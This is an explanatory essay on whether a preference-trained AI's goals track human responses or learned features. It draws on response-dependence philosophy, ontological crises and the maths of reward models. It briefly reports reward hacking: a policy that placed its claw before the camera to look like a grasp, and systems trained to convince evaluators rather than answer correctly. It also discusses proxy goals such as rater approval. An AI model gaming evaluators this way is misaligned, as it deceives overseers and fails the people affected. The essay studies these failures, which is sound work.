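# Whether a trained AI system's goal concepts are anchored in human responses or in learned features

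## The question and the ideas it rests on

Developers often train AI systems on human judgments. People compare a system's outputs and say which are better, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what they preferred. A system trained this way may end up with a goal, and what determines the content of that goal is an open question in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend). The goal might inherit a tie to human responses, like the one that may let people learn new physics and still know what "cruel" means. Or it might attach to patterns in text and images that happened to go along with good ratings, and those patterns could lose their meaning once the system's picture of the world changes.

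Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write short messages, which its developers want to comfort patients waiting for surgery. These patients are hard to survey, so the developers hire raters, show them pairs of messages, and ask which would be more comforting. After some weeks of training, the messages score well. The system's goal might now be the patients' comfort, as the developers wanted. It might instead be the raters' approval, or warm wording such as apologies, reassurance, and sentences that tell patients their worry makes sense.

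These candidates rarely give different results during training, so we can't decide between them from the ratings alone. Outside training, they can give different results. For example, a dry sentence about how many times the surgeon has done this operation may calm a patient without any warm wording, while a gushing sentence may please a rater who isn't facing surgery but irritate the patient.

Research on medical chatbots has much the same structure, though the researchers weren't training a system. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) took 65 questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. They asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient and rate a single reply. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. Separate coders found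 more validation, reassurance and non-judgmental language in the chatbot's replies, so warm wording and high ratings went together, but only loosely. The coded elements of wording explained only 22% of the variation in the empathy ratings, and the chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 when participants believed a physician had written them and 3.30 when they believed a chatbot had. The patients who had asked the questions took no part, so the study couldn't measure whether the replies made any of them feel better.

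That gap is common. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 such comparisons, 13 of which favoured the chatbots. The empathy scores came from stand-ins such as clinicians, students and people playing the patient's part. Ratings can also depend on who gives them, so "what raters would approve" is an incomplete description unless it specifies which raters. In one of the studies, on questions about lupus, rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's Chinese answers reliably above those of its human competitors, but patients did not. For the English answers, patients saw a reliable difference and rheumatologists did not.

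### Goal concepts, world models and learned features

A *goal concept* is a concept, or internal representation, that a system's goal is defined in terms of. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a working test for whether a system has a goal. A *policy* is the model that acts or answers, and that training pushes towards higher reward. It has internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. One of the paper's examples is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned parts for predicting which state an action will lead to and how much reward a state brings. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, evaluates them with both predictors and uses the results to refine its plan.

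PlaNet has an identifiable part where a goal would be represented. A language model is a single network with no such labelled part, and Ngo and colleagues treat the extent to which such networks plan towards goals as an open question. The hospital system might have no goal in their sense, only a tendency to produce certain phrases. The question would then only be which patterns trigger that tendency.

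PlaNet's predictor of states is a simple *world model*. A world model is a system's representation of what exists and how it behaves, which the system uses to predict and plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and to Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that had learned a maze took shortcuts they had never walked. Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models. Yann LeCun holds that models which generate text piece by piece lack them in principle.

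Other researchers look inside the network. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) sets two conditions. Researchers must be able to recover some property of the underlying world from the network's internal activity, and altering that activity must change the network's predictions. In its experiments, the "world" is a graph of fruit names. The model's input is only a list of fruits from a random walk over the graph, and the researchers check whether the network represents the graph's layout and whether it uses that representation. The second condition is needed because a network may build a representation that its predictions never draw on. The hospital system, likewise, could contain an excellent representation of patients' comfort while its choice of messages depended on something else.

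A *learned feature* is a pattern in the input that a trained network detects and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it more technically as a specific and often highly non-linear pattern that a particular layer of the network encodes, together with a number for how strongly the pattern is present. Ngo's earlier report, also titled *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, gives examples from image networks, which have features for edges, wheels and dog heads, and from an agent that learned to play the video game Quake III, which had a neuron that became active whenever the other side took the agent's flag.

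The flag neuron is a reason not to think of learned features as superficial. A neural network uses features to represent anything it represents, and that would include patients' comfort. So both sides can agree that the hospital system's goal concept consists of features. They disagree about its *anchor*, meaning whatever keeps the concept applying to the same things when the system's beliefs change.

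### When the world model changes

Most changes of belief are harmless here. If the hospital system learns that older patients prefer shorter messages, it can record that fact using the categories it already has. If the hospital starts using it on a children's ward, its inputs will differ from those it was trained on, which is called a *distribution shift*. Its messages may get worse, but its categories can stay the same.

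A *revision of the world model* is a change in the model's categories. Peter de Blanc (2011) argued in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that if an agent's goal refers to states or objects in its model of the environment (its "ontology"), the goal may no longer be well defined once the agent replaces that model. He called this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent with a classical physics model whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms at all, it is no longer obvious which states it should prefer. De Blanc also sketched a way to translate goals from an old model to a new one. The entry *Ontological crisis* on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI and rationality, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith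 in God and finds that motives resting on that faith no longer make sense.

In the hospital example, the system might at first represent patients as calm or distressed. With more training, it might predict better by using finer categories: pain signals, stress hormones, expectations about the next hour, and a habit of answering nurses politely. Comfort is not one of the new categories, and several that were once grouped under it now vary separately. A goal written in the old terms therefore doesn't specify what to do for a patient who has low stress hormones but expects the worst.

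### How training from ratings works

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a *base model*, a language model already trained on a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which developers first train this model to imitate answers that people wrote. They then have it produce several answers to the same prompt and ask people to compare them, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions that people are inconsistent when they assign reward values directly, and comparisons also help with this problem.

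The developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people preferred. Its purpose is to score any answer, including the great majority that people don't have time to read. The policy then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers and repeat the process.

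In the hospital, the raters stand in for the patients and the reward model stands in for the raters, so the process never measures any patient's comfort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the field has put almost no effort into asking whether the responses it collects from raters are preferences or just opinions formed on the spot and influenced by how the question is asked. If that is right, some of what the reward model learns to predict is a product of how the questions were asked.

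*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes two newer methods that shorten or change the path from human judgments to the trained model. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Constitutional AI has the model criticise and revise its own outputs against written principles, which replaces much of the human labelling. A frontier system typically goes through several kinds of training. Besides human feedback, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rewards for answers that can be checked automatically and "character training" meant to shape the system's values, so human ratings are one influence on such a system's goals and possibly not the largest.

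### Three meanings of "anchored in human responses"

A goal can be *caused by* human responses, as almost any goal that comes out of training on ratings is. If the raters had preferred curt messages, the hospital system would write curt messages. A goal can also be *about* human responses, meaning that the system represents success in terms of how people respond, so a message counts as successful because the patient felt relief. Or the system can *have* responses like ours, in which case something in it would react to a frightened patient roughly as a decent nurse does, and would guide what it writes, whether or not the system had any thoughts about human reactions.

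Moral philosophers make a related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates the claim that moral thoughts are themselves sentimental from the claim that moral facts are related to our sentimental responses. The second claim leads to the theory of *response-dependent concepts*, which apply to a thing because of how suitable subjects would respond to it in suitable conditions. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* uses "disgusting" as its example.

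Being caused by human responses does not give a goal either of the other properties. Breeders' taste produced the pug's flat face, but the face is not about anyone's taste and has no taste of its own. Ngo makes the same point about machines in his earlier report, where he argues that the reward function shapes a policy's goals, but that those goals ultimately depend on the internal representations the policy learns. Both of his accounts describe a policy trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human evaluators rewarded this because it looked to them like a grasp. Human approval caused this behaviour, but the policy need not have represented approval or seen grasping as the evaluators did. Representing how the claw, ball and camera were arranged would have been enough. The *International AI Safety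 Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar result with written answers, where feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly.

The other two properties can also occur separately. A television producer may be very good at predicting when an audience will laugh without finding any of the jokes funny. A toddler who cries when another child cries has the response but no theory of what people in general would feel.

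A goal about human responses can also be about the wrong ones. A hospital system that aims at its raters' approval instead of its patients' comfort has the wrong goal, even though both are human responses.

### The two positions

The case that a trained system's goal concepts are tied to human responses begins with the base model. It learned from text by people who often wrote about fear, relief and consolation, and predicting such text well takes some grasp of how people react. Training on ratings would then only have to select a concept the model already has. Kokotajlo (2025) argues similarly about developers' intentions in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario. He says AI systems can already understand human concepts, so they can probably tell when their behaviour departs from what the developers meant. He adds that a system may understand an intention without adopting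 it.

An older version comes from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whom Yudkowsky (2008) quotes in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then be rewarded for human happiness. He rejected the objection that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, answering that a superintelligent machine would be better at recognition than any human and that no such picture would fool it.

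Yudkowsky's reply is an early statement of the learned-feature position. He called the labels on training examples a "shadow" of the concept in the labeller's mind, since many concepts would produce the same labels. Photographs marked as smiles or non-smiles fit both the concept of a human smile and a concept that includes molecular smiley faces. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises. In 2004 Hibbard amended his plan so that human expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, since the machine could mass-produce whatever matched its own concept of a programmer saying yes.

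A great many concepts fit the data, but this does not show that training is likely to produce a strange one. Language models have since learned to sort ordinary cases of kindness or comfort much as people do. However, the rival concepts agree on ordinary cases, so this does not settle which one a model has learned. Kokotajlo notes that many proxies would have earned high reward in training, and so would the goal the developers intended.

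The two positions lead to different predictions about what happens when the system revises its world model. If the hospital system's goal is about patients' responses, the revision changes how the system describes a comforted patient but not which patients count as comforted. Patients still either feel relief or don't, and the system can look for relief under its new description. A system that had responses like ours would also keep counting the same patients as comforted, because it would still react to a frightened patient whatever it now believed patients were made of. If the goal is instead attached to a learned feature that only correlated with good ratings, nothing directs the system to look for relief. The feature may have no counterpart in the new categories, which is the crisis de Blanc described, or it may survive and continue to select messages that comfort nobody.

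Steady behaviour before and after a change of beliefs is weak evidence that a system's goal is tied to human responses, because a goal about warm wording would also survive the change. Warm wording is a pattern in text, which does not depend on what the system believes about patients. De Blanc notes that an agent whose goal concerns only its own inputs avoids the crisis. A goal about patients' comfort is more exposed because it refers to something in the world. The evidence is stronger if the test includes messages for which judging by wording, approval and comfort would give different answers.

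## How human value concepts are tied to human responses

Philosophers usually explain the tie between concepts and responses with the example of colour. A ripe tomato is red, and it looks red to people with ordinary eyesight in ordinary daylight. The two facts go together so regularly that we can write them as an equivalence:

*x is red if and only if x would look red to normal observers in normal conditions.*

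The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a *basic equation* (his account is the subject of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*). Its general form is that x is F if and only if suitable subjects would respond to x with R in conditions C. Wright prefers R to be a judgment, while others use sensations, emotions or desires. For a "comforting" message, the subjects could be patients waiting for surgery, R a drop in their fear, and C that they are awake and have read it. For "good", *Response-Dependence* (Yates, 2008) discusses a version in which R is approval. The part that specifies the subjects and C is the *conditions clause*.

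A basic equation can be true even when responses have nothing to do with what makes a thing F. A square tile looks square to normal observers in normal conditions, but their seeing it that way doesn't make it square. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that pious acts are the ones the gods love, but Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the acts pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are already pious. Wright calls this a disagreement about the "order of determination". A concept is response-dependent only if Euthyphro's order is right for it, meaning that responses determine which things the concept applies to rather than merely detect them.

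### The 1989 symposium

In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Michael Smith, Lewis and Johnston tried to work out the equation for value. Smith's paper opens with the puzzle that makes dispositional theories attractive. When I judge that an act is right, I seem to express a belief and also to have some motive to do it, at least if I'm not depressed or irrational. But motives require desires, and on a view that goes back to David Hume, no belief about the world guarantees a desire. A dispositional theory resolves this conflict by treating the judgment as a belief about what people would desire in suitable conditions.

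In a paper on value in general, reprinted in 1999, David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing to be desiring to desire, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes desires to smoke but doesn't value smoking. The ideal condition was full imaginative acquaintance, which means having imagined as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like for the thing to be so. Someone wondering whether fame is a value would have to imagine the photographers at the gate as well as the applause. Lewis thought a speaker who calls something a value starts by claiming that all of humanity has the disposition to value it and, if challenged, falls back on smaller groups and finally on himself.

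Lewis called his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but it still allows for mistakes. A person who wants to want fame may be wrong about its value because he has imagined only the applause.

Smith made the narrower proposal that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to principles of reason. His example of such a principle is that relieving someone's pain is desirable, other things equal. He defended the appeal to reason with a comparison borrowed from Philippa Foot. The people of Leningrad defended their city because they loved it, but they could have admitted that they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up there, so they had no grounds to disapprove of a Berliner for his different attachment. We do disapprove of people who care nothing for justice, and Smith thought this makes sense only if there are reasons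 for justice that would move any rational creature. He conceded that there may be no such principles of reason, in which case every judgment that an act is right would be false unless we changed what we mean by "right".

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent". He proposed that something is a value when practical reason supports valuing it. Like Smith, he used the notion of good reasons to define value. Lewis used only psychological terms, so his is the only one of the three accounts on which a complete survey of people's dispositions could in principle settle what is valuable.

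### Wright's conditions

Wright wanted a test for whether responses determine what a concept applies to. He started with colour and described the normal conditions for judging it. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that of a cloudy summer noon. The observer is attentive, has normal eyesight and understands the colour word.

Chameleons are a counterexample to the basic equation. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. If someone turned on the light to see it properly, it would turn green. The basic equation therefore implies that it is not red now, although it is. Wright's solution was to move the conditions to the front: *if conditions C hold, then x is red if and only if the observer judges that it is red.* The revised equation does not apply to the chameleon in the dark, because conditions C do not hold there.

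He then required four things of the revised equation:

- **It must be knowable a priori.** Anyone who understands the concept can see that the equation is true without doing experiments. "Red" passes. "Square" fails, because we can measure sides and angles, and people had to find out from experience that careful looking agrees with the ruler.
- **The conditions must have substance.** C can't be "whatever it takes to get the colour right", since with a clause like that every concept would pass, including "square".
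- **The conditions must be independent.** Describing C must not presuppose facts about which things are F, since the responses are supposed to settle those facts.
- **There must be no better explanation.** I am in pain if and only if I judge that I am, and this meets the other three requirements. But it does so because people don't go wrong about their own pain, and not because judging makes it hurt.

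Wright concluded that morality, unlike colour, fails the test. His example is the judgment that Jones's remark was "culpably insensitive". A good judge would know Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and give the matter full attention. But a bully could do all that and still see nothing wrong with the remark, so Wright added that the judge must be morally suitable. Whether someone is morally suitable is itself a moral question, so the conditions are no longer independent of moral judgment. They also lose their substance, because it is hard to see how a judge who met them all could be wrong.

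Most accounts of this kind face the same problem. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out that their defenders rarely count all of our actual responses and instead privilege some of them, which raises the question of why those responses should be privileged.

"Comforting" does better than "culpably insensitive" on Wright's test because a developer can specify which patients should read a message, and in what state, without first deciding which messages comfort people. But a developer who wants raters to identify cruel messages has to decide whose sense of cruelty to trust, and can't do that using only a neutral description of the raters.

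Johnston later raised a different difficulty, which Yates calls the "missing explanation" argument. We ordinarily think that a tomato is disposed to look red because it is red, and this seems to be a real explanation. But if "red" just means "disposed to look red", the explanation becomes "it is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red", which explains nothing. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied that we can ask either why the tomato has the disposition or why the disposition is showing itself now, and that having the disposition does help to explain why the tomato looks red now. Yates adds that Johnston's argument, even if it works, is about our ordinary concept of red, so the property of being red could still turn out to be a disposition to look red.

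### What people favour and what it is right to favour

The theories so far differ on whether a value is what people *would* favour or what they would have good reason to favour. *Fitting-attitude* theories define value in the second way. A dispositionalist thinks a joke is funny if it amuses normal people in standard conditions. On the fitting-attitude view, it is funny if amusement is the right response, so a joke could amuse normal people without being funny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that, on this view, calling something funny endorses being amused by it rather than reporting or predicting amusement.

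Spencer Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, contrasts English words for causing a response, such as "fear-inducing", with words for deserving one, such as "blameworthy".

Fitting-attitude theories have to explain what makes a response fitting, which is difficult because there can be good reasons for an attitude that have nothing to do with its object. If a dictator will imprison your brother unless you admire the dictator, you have an excellent reason to admire him, but that doesn't make him admirable. Philosophers call this the *wrong kind of reason* problem. The theories may also be circular. W. D. Ross objected that admiring something already involves thinking it good, so we can't explain "good" as "worthy of admiration".

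The choice between these theories affects what we can learn from ratings. When a rater clicks on one of two messages, the click records that she preferred it on that occasion, not that she was right to. Asking instead "Which message *should* a patient find comforting?" doesn't solve this problem, because her answer is still only her opinion about what patients should feel.

If a dispositional theory is true of comfort, a developer can measure how comforting a message is by collecting enough responses from the right people in the right conditions, because those responses are samples of what makes it comforting. If a fitting-attitude theory is true of cruelty, ratings can be very good evidence of cruelty, but someone has to use judgment that isn't in the data to decide when to believe them.

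### Why new physics leaves these concepts alone

Suppose for now that "cruel" is response-dependent, despite Wright's doubts. The argument that it would survive a revolution in physics then has four steps.

1. An act is cruel because of how suitable people would respond to it in suitable conditions.
2. A full statement of this mentions people, a response and some circumstances. It doesn't mention atoms, fields or anything else that matter might consist of.
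3. A new theory of matter changes what people believe about the composition of the act, its victim and themselves. It doesn't, on its own, change how they respond to the act.
4. The same acts therefore go on producing the same responses, and "cruel" goes on applying to them.

De Blanc's temperature-seeking agent had no such protection, because its goal was defined in terms of atoms. Someone with a response-dependent concept doesn't have to know what the thing it refers to is made of. In Pettit's account, "red" refers to whichever property causes red sensations in normal conditions, and physicists have to find out what that property is.

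Suppose a student spends a term learning quantum mechanics. She used to think of electrons as tiny marbles, and now knows that they don't have definite positions the way marbles do. After the exam, she sees some boys throwing stones at a dog. She is as appalled as she would have been before the course, and she still calls it cruel, even though her understanding of what stones and dogs are made of has changed.

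The example fits the argument but is weaker evidence than it seems. Her concepts of a dog, a stone and a square also survived the term of quantum mechanics, and "square" fails Wright's test for response-dependence. She applies all three by looking, touching or measuring, not by working up from particles. So the fact that a concept survives learning quantum mechanics isn't evidence that it is response-dependent.

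A chemist can show that a stone everyone called gold was never gold. Response-dependent concepts are protected from this kind of discovery. If a message is comforting because it makes patients less afraid, no discovery about the chemistry of fear could show that the messages that had this effect were never comforting.

The believer who loses faith in God is a harder case. If "sinful" means "against God's will", then by his new beliefs nothing is sinful. The same happens to "pious" on Euthyphro's response-dependent account, where an act is pious because the gods love it. If there are no gods, no act can be pious. On Socrates' account the concept might survive, since acts could still have the quality the gods were supposed to admire. Here response-dependence makes a concept *more* fragile, because step 2 replaces a reliance on physics with a reliance on the existence of the subjects and their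 responses. Accepting quantum mechanics doesn't require giving up the belief that people exist and feel fear. A change of world model that did away with people, or split fear into several unrelated states, would do more harm to a concept based on fear.

The believer's responses may change too. He used to feel guilty about working on Sundays, and the guilt fades because it depended on the belief that God had forbidden it. His horror at seeing someone hurt a child stays because it didn't depend on such a belief. So step 3 holds only for responses that don't depend on the beliefs that are changing. A new theory of matter is a safe example because few of our feelings depend on our theory of matter.

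### Having the responses and knowing about them

The student called the boys cruel without consulting an equation. Pettit insists that the equation "belongs to us theorists" and that people who use the word "red" perfectly well may have no idea of normal conditions. They can learn the word when someone points at red things because red things already look alike to them. They also learn to correct themselves. If two people disagree about a coat's color, they take it to the window, and if they still disagree, they wonder about each other's eyes. On Pettit's account, normal conditions are just the ones that survive this habit of sorting out disagreements.

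Someone can also apply a concept by using a theory, without having the responses. A colour-blind decorator who has memorised the paint catalogues and studied which colours clients call warm may choose reds as accurately as any other decorator. But her choices depend on beliefs about labels and other people. If a supplier mixes up the labels, the paint on the wall won't look wrong to her. A colleague with normal eyesight would notice at once, even if he believed something absurd about what colour is.

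In ordinary human life, then, value concepts seem to stay stable mostly because people have the responses those concepts are tied to. A person's theory of these responses can change along with their other beliefs about the world, but the responses mostly don't depend on the theory.

Human responses are not enough on their own. Without the habit of correcting her responses, a person would know only what looks red to her at the moment. Responses also fade, and knowledge about responses can then make up for the loss. A nurse who has worked on a burns ward for twenty years may no longer flinch at things that would horrify a visitor, but she may still handle frightened patients well because she remembers that they aren't used to it.

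If the hospital system only predicts how patients feel, it is in the same position as the decorator. It could be very accurate, but only as long as its beliefs about patients stayed correct.

### When people respond differently

The phrase "suitable subjects" in the equation suggests that they all respond alike, but the patients and rheumatologists in the lupus study did not. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, explains why such differences are a problem for dispositional theories. If something must draw the response from everybody to be a value, there may be no values, because there may be nothing everybody responds to in that way. If a response from some group is enough, things are valuable only relative to a person or group.

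Limited disagreement among judges may be tolerable. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, considers a form of affirmative action that some suitable judges would approve of and others disapprove of. He accepts that it would be neither permissible nor impermissible. This goes against common sense, but he thinks common sense may be wrong here, as long as few actions fall into this middle category.

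Egan's own solution changes what a value judgment is about. On this account, when I judge that solitude is a value, I attribute to myself the property of being disposed to value it. If you make the same judgment, you attribute the same property to yourself. We can therefore accept or reject the same thing even if it isn't true of both of us.

Tying value concepts to human responses suits matters of taste better than morality. Michael Smith notes that when people disagree about whether Turner or Pollock was the better painter, we are often content to let the disagreement stand. When they disagree about how much justice matters, we assume that at least one of them is wrong, and we ask for reasons.

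People who agree that an act is wrong may feel differently about it. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, describes a Tibetan monk who survived when Chinese soldiers killed most of the members of his monastery. The monk said he felt deep sadness about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger, disgust or bitterness, and Koons thinks none of these would be inappropriate. The same feelings are fitting reactions to things that aren't immoral, such as incompetence. He concludes that no single emotion can serve as R, the response that is supposed to define wrongness, and that our emotions are reactions to a wrongness that something else determines.

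A defender could instead take the response R to be a judgment. Koons himself finds such accounts less worrying, because a judgment is easier to criticise as irrational. Lewis takes the response to be a desire to desire, which also avoids the search for a special moral emotion, but Koons objects that desires could easily have been different.

### When people change

Lewis had raised this worry about his own theory. Human psychology might have been such that, even under ideal conditions, we valued "seasickness and petty sleaze" above everything else. It seems wrong to say that these would then have been values, and Lewis admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. Simon Blackburn made the same point about a future change in attitudes. If everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it still wouldn't be permissible, and the change would mean, he wrote,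 "that everybody has deteriorated". In *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, Brad Thompson gives the example of slavery, which would still be immoral if everyone in the future came to accept it.

The standard reply is to *rigidify* the equation, or tie it to the responses people actually have now. Yates credits the idea to Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone (1980). In Peter Railton's version for colour, a thing is red if it gives an impression of redness to normal humans "as they actually are". Suppose surgeons altered everyone's vision so that grass looked the way tomatoes do now. Under the rigidified equation, grass would still be green, and people would see it wrongly. Likewise, cruelty to animals would still be bad if everyone began to enjoy it, because people as they are now disapprove of it.

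Railton accepts that colour concepts are tied to our present responses, but he denies that value concepts are. He imagines a future in which humans reproduce by cloning and no longer care about kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Bill and Ethan. Ed is Ethan's clone, though neither of them knows it, and he would get more out of talking to Bill. If we tie "good" to our present feelings about family, we have to say that talking to Ethan would be better for Ed, and that people of his time have become blind to the value of kinship. Railton thinks "good" is more like "bitter", since what tastes bitter to one population may taste sweet to another. But if value is relative to populations in this way, cruelty to animals is good for any population that approves of it.

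What counts as "comforting", like what counts as "bitter", depends on how people respond. If patients fifty years from now take comfort from survival statistics, then survival statistics will be comforting. But most people want "cruel" to keep applying to the same acts even if responses to those acts change. A developer therefore has to decide for each concept whether to fix a system's goals to present responses.

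Rigidifying also makes our present responses look arbitrary. People who valued petty sleaze could rigidify too, and they would say that petty sleaze is valuable in every possible world, including ours. Lewis thought rigidifying made his worry harder to express but didn't remove it. Smith likewise found it unsatisfying to hear that I would, given my present values, dislike a version of myself who didn't care about justice. That other self might dislike me just as much, and Smith wanted a reason to think that one of us is mistaken. A related objection, Moral Twin Earth, is that two communities with different rigidified concepts would only seem to disagree, because they would mean different things.

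Vallentyne argues that a rigidified account isn't response-dependent. He compares it to defining "water" as the stuff with the same chemical structure as the clear liquid in our rivers. We use the rivers to pick out H2O, but water has no necessary connection with rivers. Similarly, if people as they are now disapprove of exactly those acts that fail to maximise happiness, then on a rigidified account wrongness simply is the failure to maximise happiness, and people's disapproval only serves to identify it.

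Vallentyne's conclusion depends on counting two properties as one whenever they necessarily go together, and he acknowledges that it wouldn't follow on some finer-grained ways of individuating properties. Spencer Smith argues against treating properties as identical in this way for words like "blameworthy". To be blameworthy is to be worthy of blame, even if acting from ill will is what makes a person blameworthy.

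If Vallentyne is right, rigidifying a response-dependent concept removes some of its protection against new discoveries. The concept then refers to whatever underlying feature our responses picked out, as "gold" refers to a metal, and people can be wrong about which things have that feature.

Even if he is wrong, the rigidified equation creates a practical problem. Suppose that in a hundred years everyone has become callous, and someone invents a way of treating animals that nobody alive today has thought of. On the rigidified equation, there is a fact about whether the treatment is cruel, and it depends on how people of our time would have responded. But people then couldn't find out by watching an animal go through it and noticing how they felt. They would have to reconstruct our responses from films, diaries and old surveys.

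## What a human rating passes on to a reward model

After a few weeks of rating, the hospital's developers have a long list of comparisons. Each entry holds a prompt, two messages and a note of which one the rater chose. To turn such a list into a reward model, developers usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every message has a score, and that raters choose the higher-scoring message more often but not always. If *d* is the score of message A minus the score of message B, then

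*probability that the rater chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))*

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then *d* is 1 and the probability is about 0.73.

A network learns to assign the scores through training that adjusts it to reduce a *loss*. For each comparison the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. If she chose A, which had a probability of 0.73, the loss is about 0.31. If she chose B, which had a probability of 0.27, the loss is about 1.31, and training lowers A's score relative to B's. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual network, a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number.

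Only the difference between two scores affects the probability, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The scores have no natural zero, so no particular score marks the point where a message starts to be comforting. A rater who sees two frightening messages still has to pick one. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative on the screen. Some developers have let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer won.

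### What drops out

The reward model has a counterpart for only some of the terms in the basic equation for "comforting".

| In the basic equation | In the reward model |
|---|---|
| The message | The message together with its prompt |
| "is comforting" | Scores higher than some other message |
| Suitable subjects, such as patients waiting for surgery | No input |
| The response, such as a drop in fear | A rater's choice, which training uses and the finished model never sees |
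| Suitable conditions, such as being awake and having read the message | No input |
| "would respond" | A prediction, including for messages nobody has rated |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects the ratings but isn't available to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, her mood and the day of the week, and it can include the question she was answering. In one well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the combined data cannot determine which question produced which choice.

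Suppose raters choose a warm message to patients over a dry one 80% of the time. The best-fitting scores put the warm message about 1.39 ahead. These scores would be the same whether every rater chose the warm message four times out of five, or four-fifths of the raters always chose it and the rest never did. In the second case, a fifth of the patients might be better off with the dry message, but the reward model ranks the warm one higher for everybody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't reveal what types of rater are in the pool, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

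Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when raters differ, the standard method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats each of the alternatives. This reflects how often raters prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has customers who mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

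Researchers can restore some of this information. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) adds an input representing the individual rater, estimated from a few of their choices. Dropping the reward model doesn't help, however. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation, which does without one, has no theory of whose preferences count either.

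Even a reward model with all the missing inputs wouldn't have to be about human responses. A model trained on people's judgments of which tiles look closer to square could predict those judgments very well by measuring angles, without representing anyone looking at the tiles. A network trained on human responses can predict them from whatever causes them, or from anything that accompanies the cause.

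### Two reward functions for the same ratings

The hospital example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the raters compared only messages A, B and C. One candidate reward function scores a message by how much it reduces the patient's fear, and the other counts its warm phrases. The comfort scores are invented for illustration.

| Message | Comfort | Warm phrases |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Your operation is at ten." | 0 | 0 |
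| B. "Your operation is at ten. It's normal to feel nervous." | 1 | 1 |
| C. "Your operation is at ten. It's normal to feel nervous, and we'll look after you." | 2 | 2 |
| D. "Your surgeon has done this operation 900 times." | 2 | 0 |
| E. "We're so sorry. Of course you're scared, but whatever happens, we'll be here for you." | −1 | 3 |

The two functions give identical scores to A, B and C, so they predict the same probabilities and have the same loss, however many times the raters compare these three messages. They disagree about D and E. The comfort function gives a 95% probability that D beats E, because the phrase "whatever happens" in E is alarming to read before surgery, while the phrase-counting function gives a 95% probability that E beats D.

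The comparisons don't favor either function. The network's choice between them depends on what it already represents and which pattern is easier to learn. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the general limit that scores can be compared meaningfully only between items, or features, that similar training comparisons connect. The network will still produce a score for E, but the score doesn't show that it is a guess.

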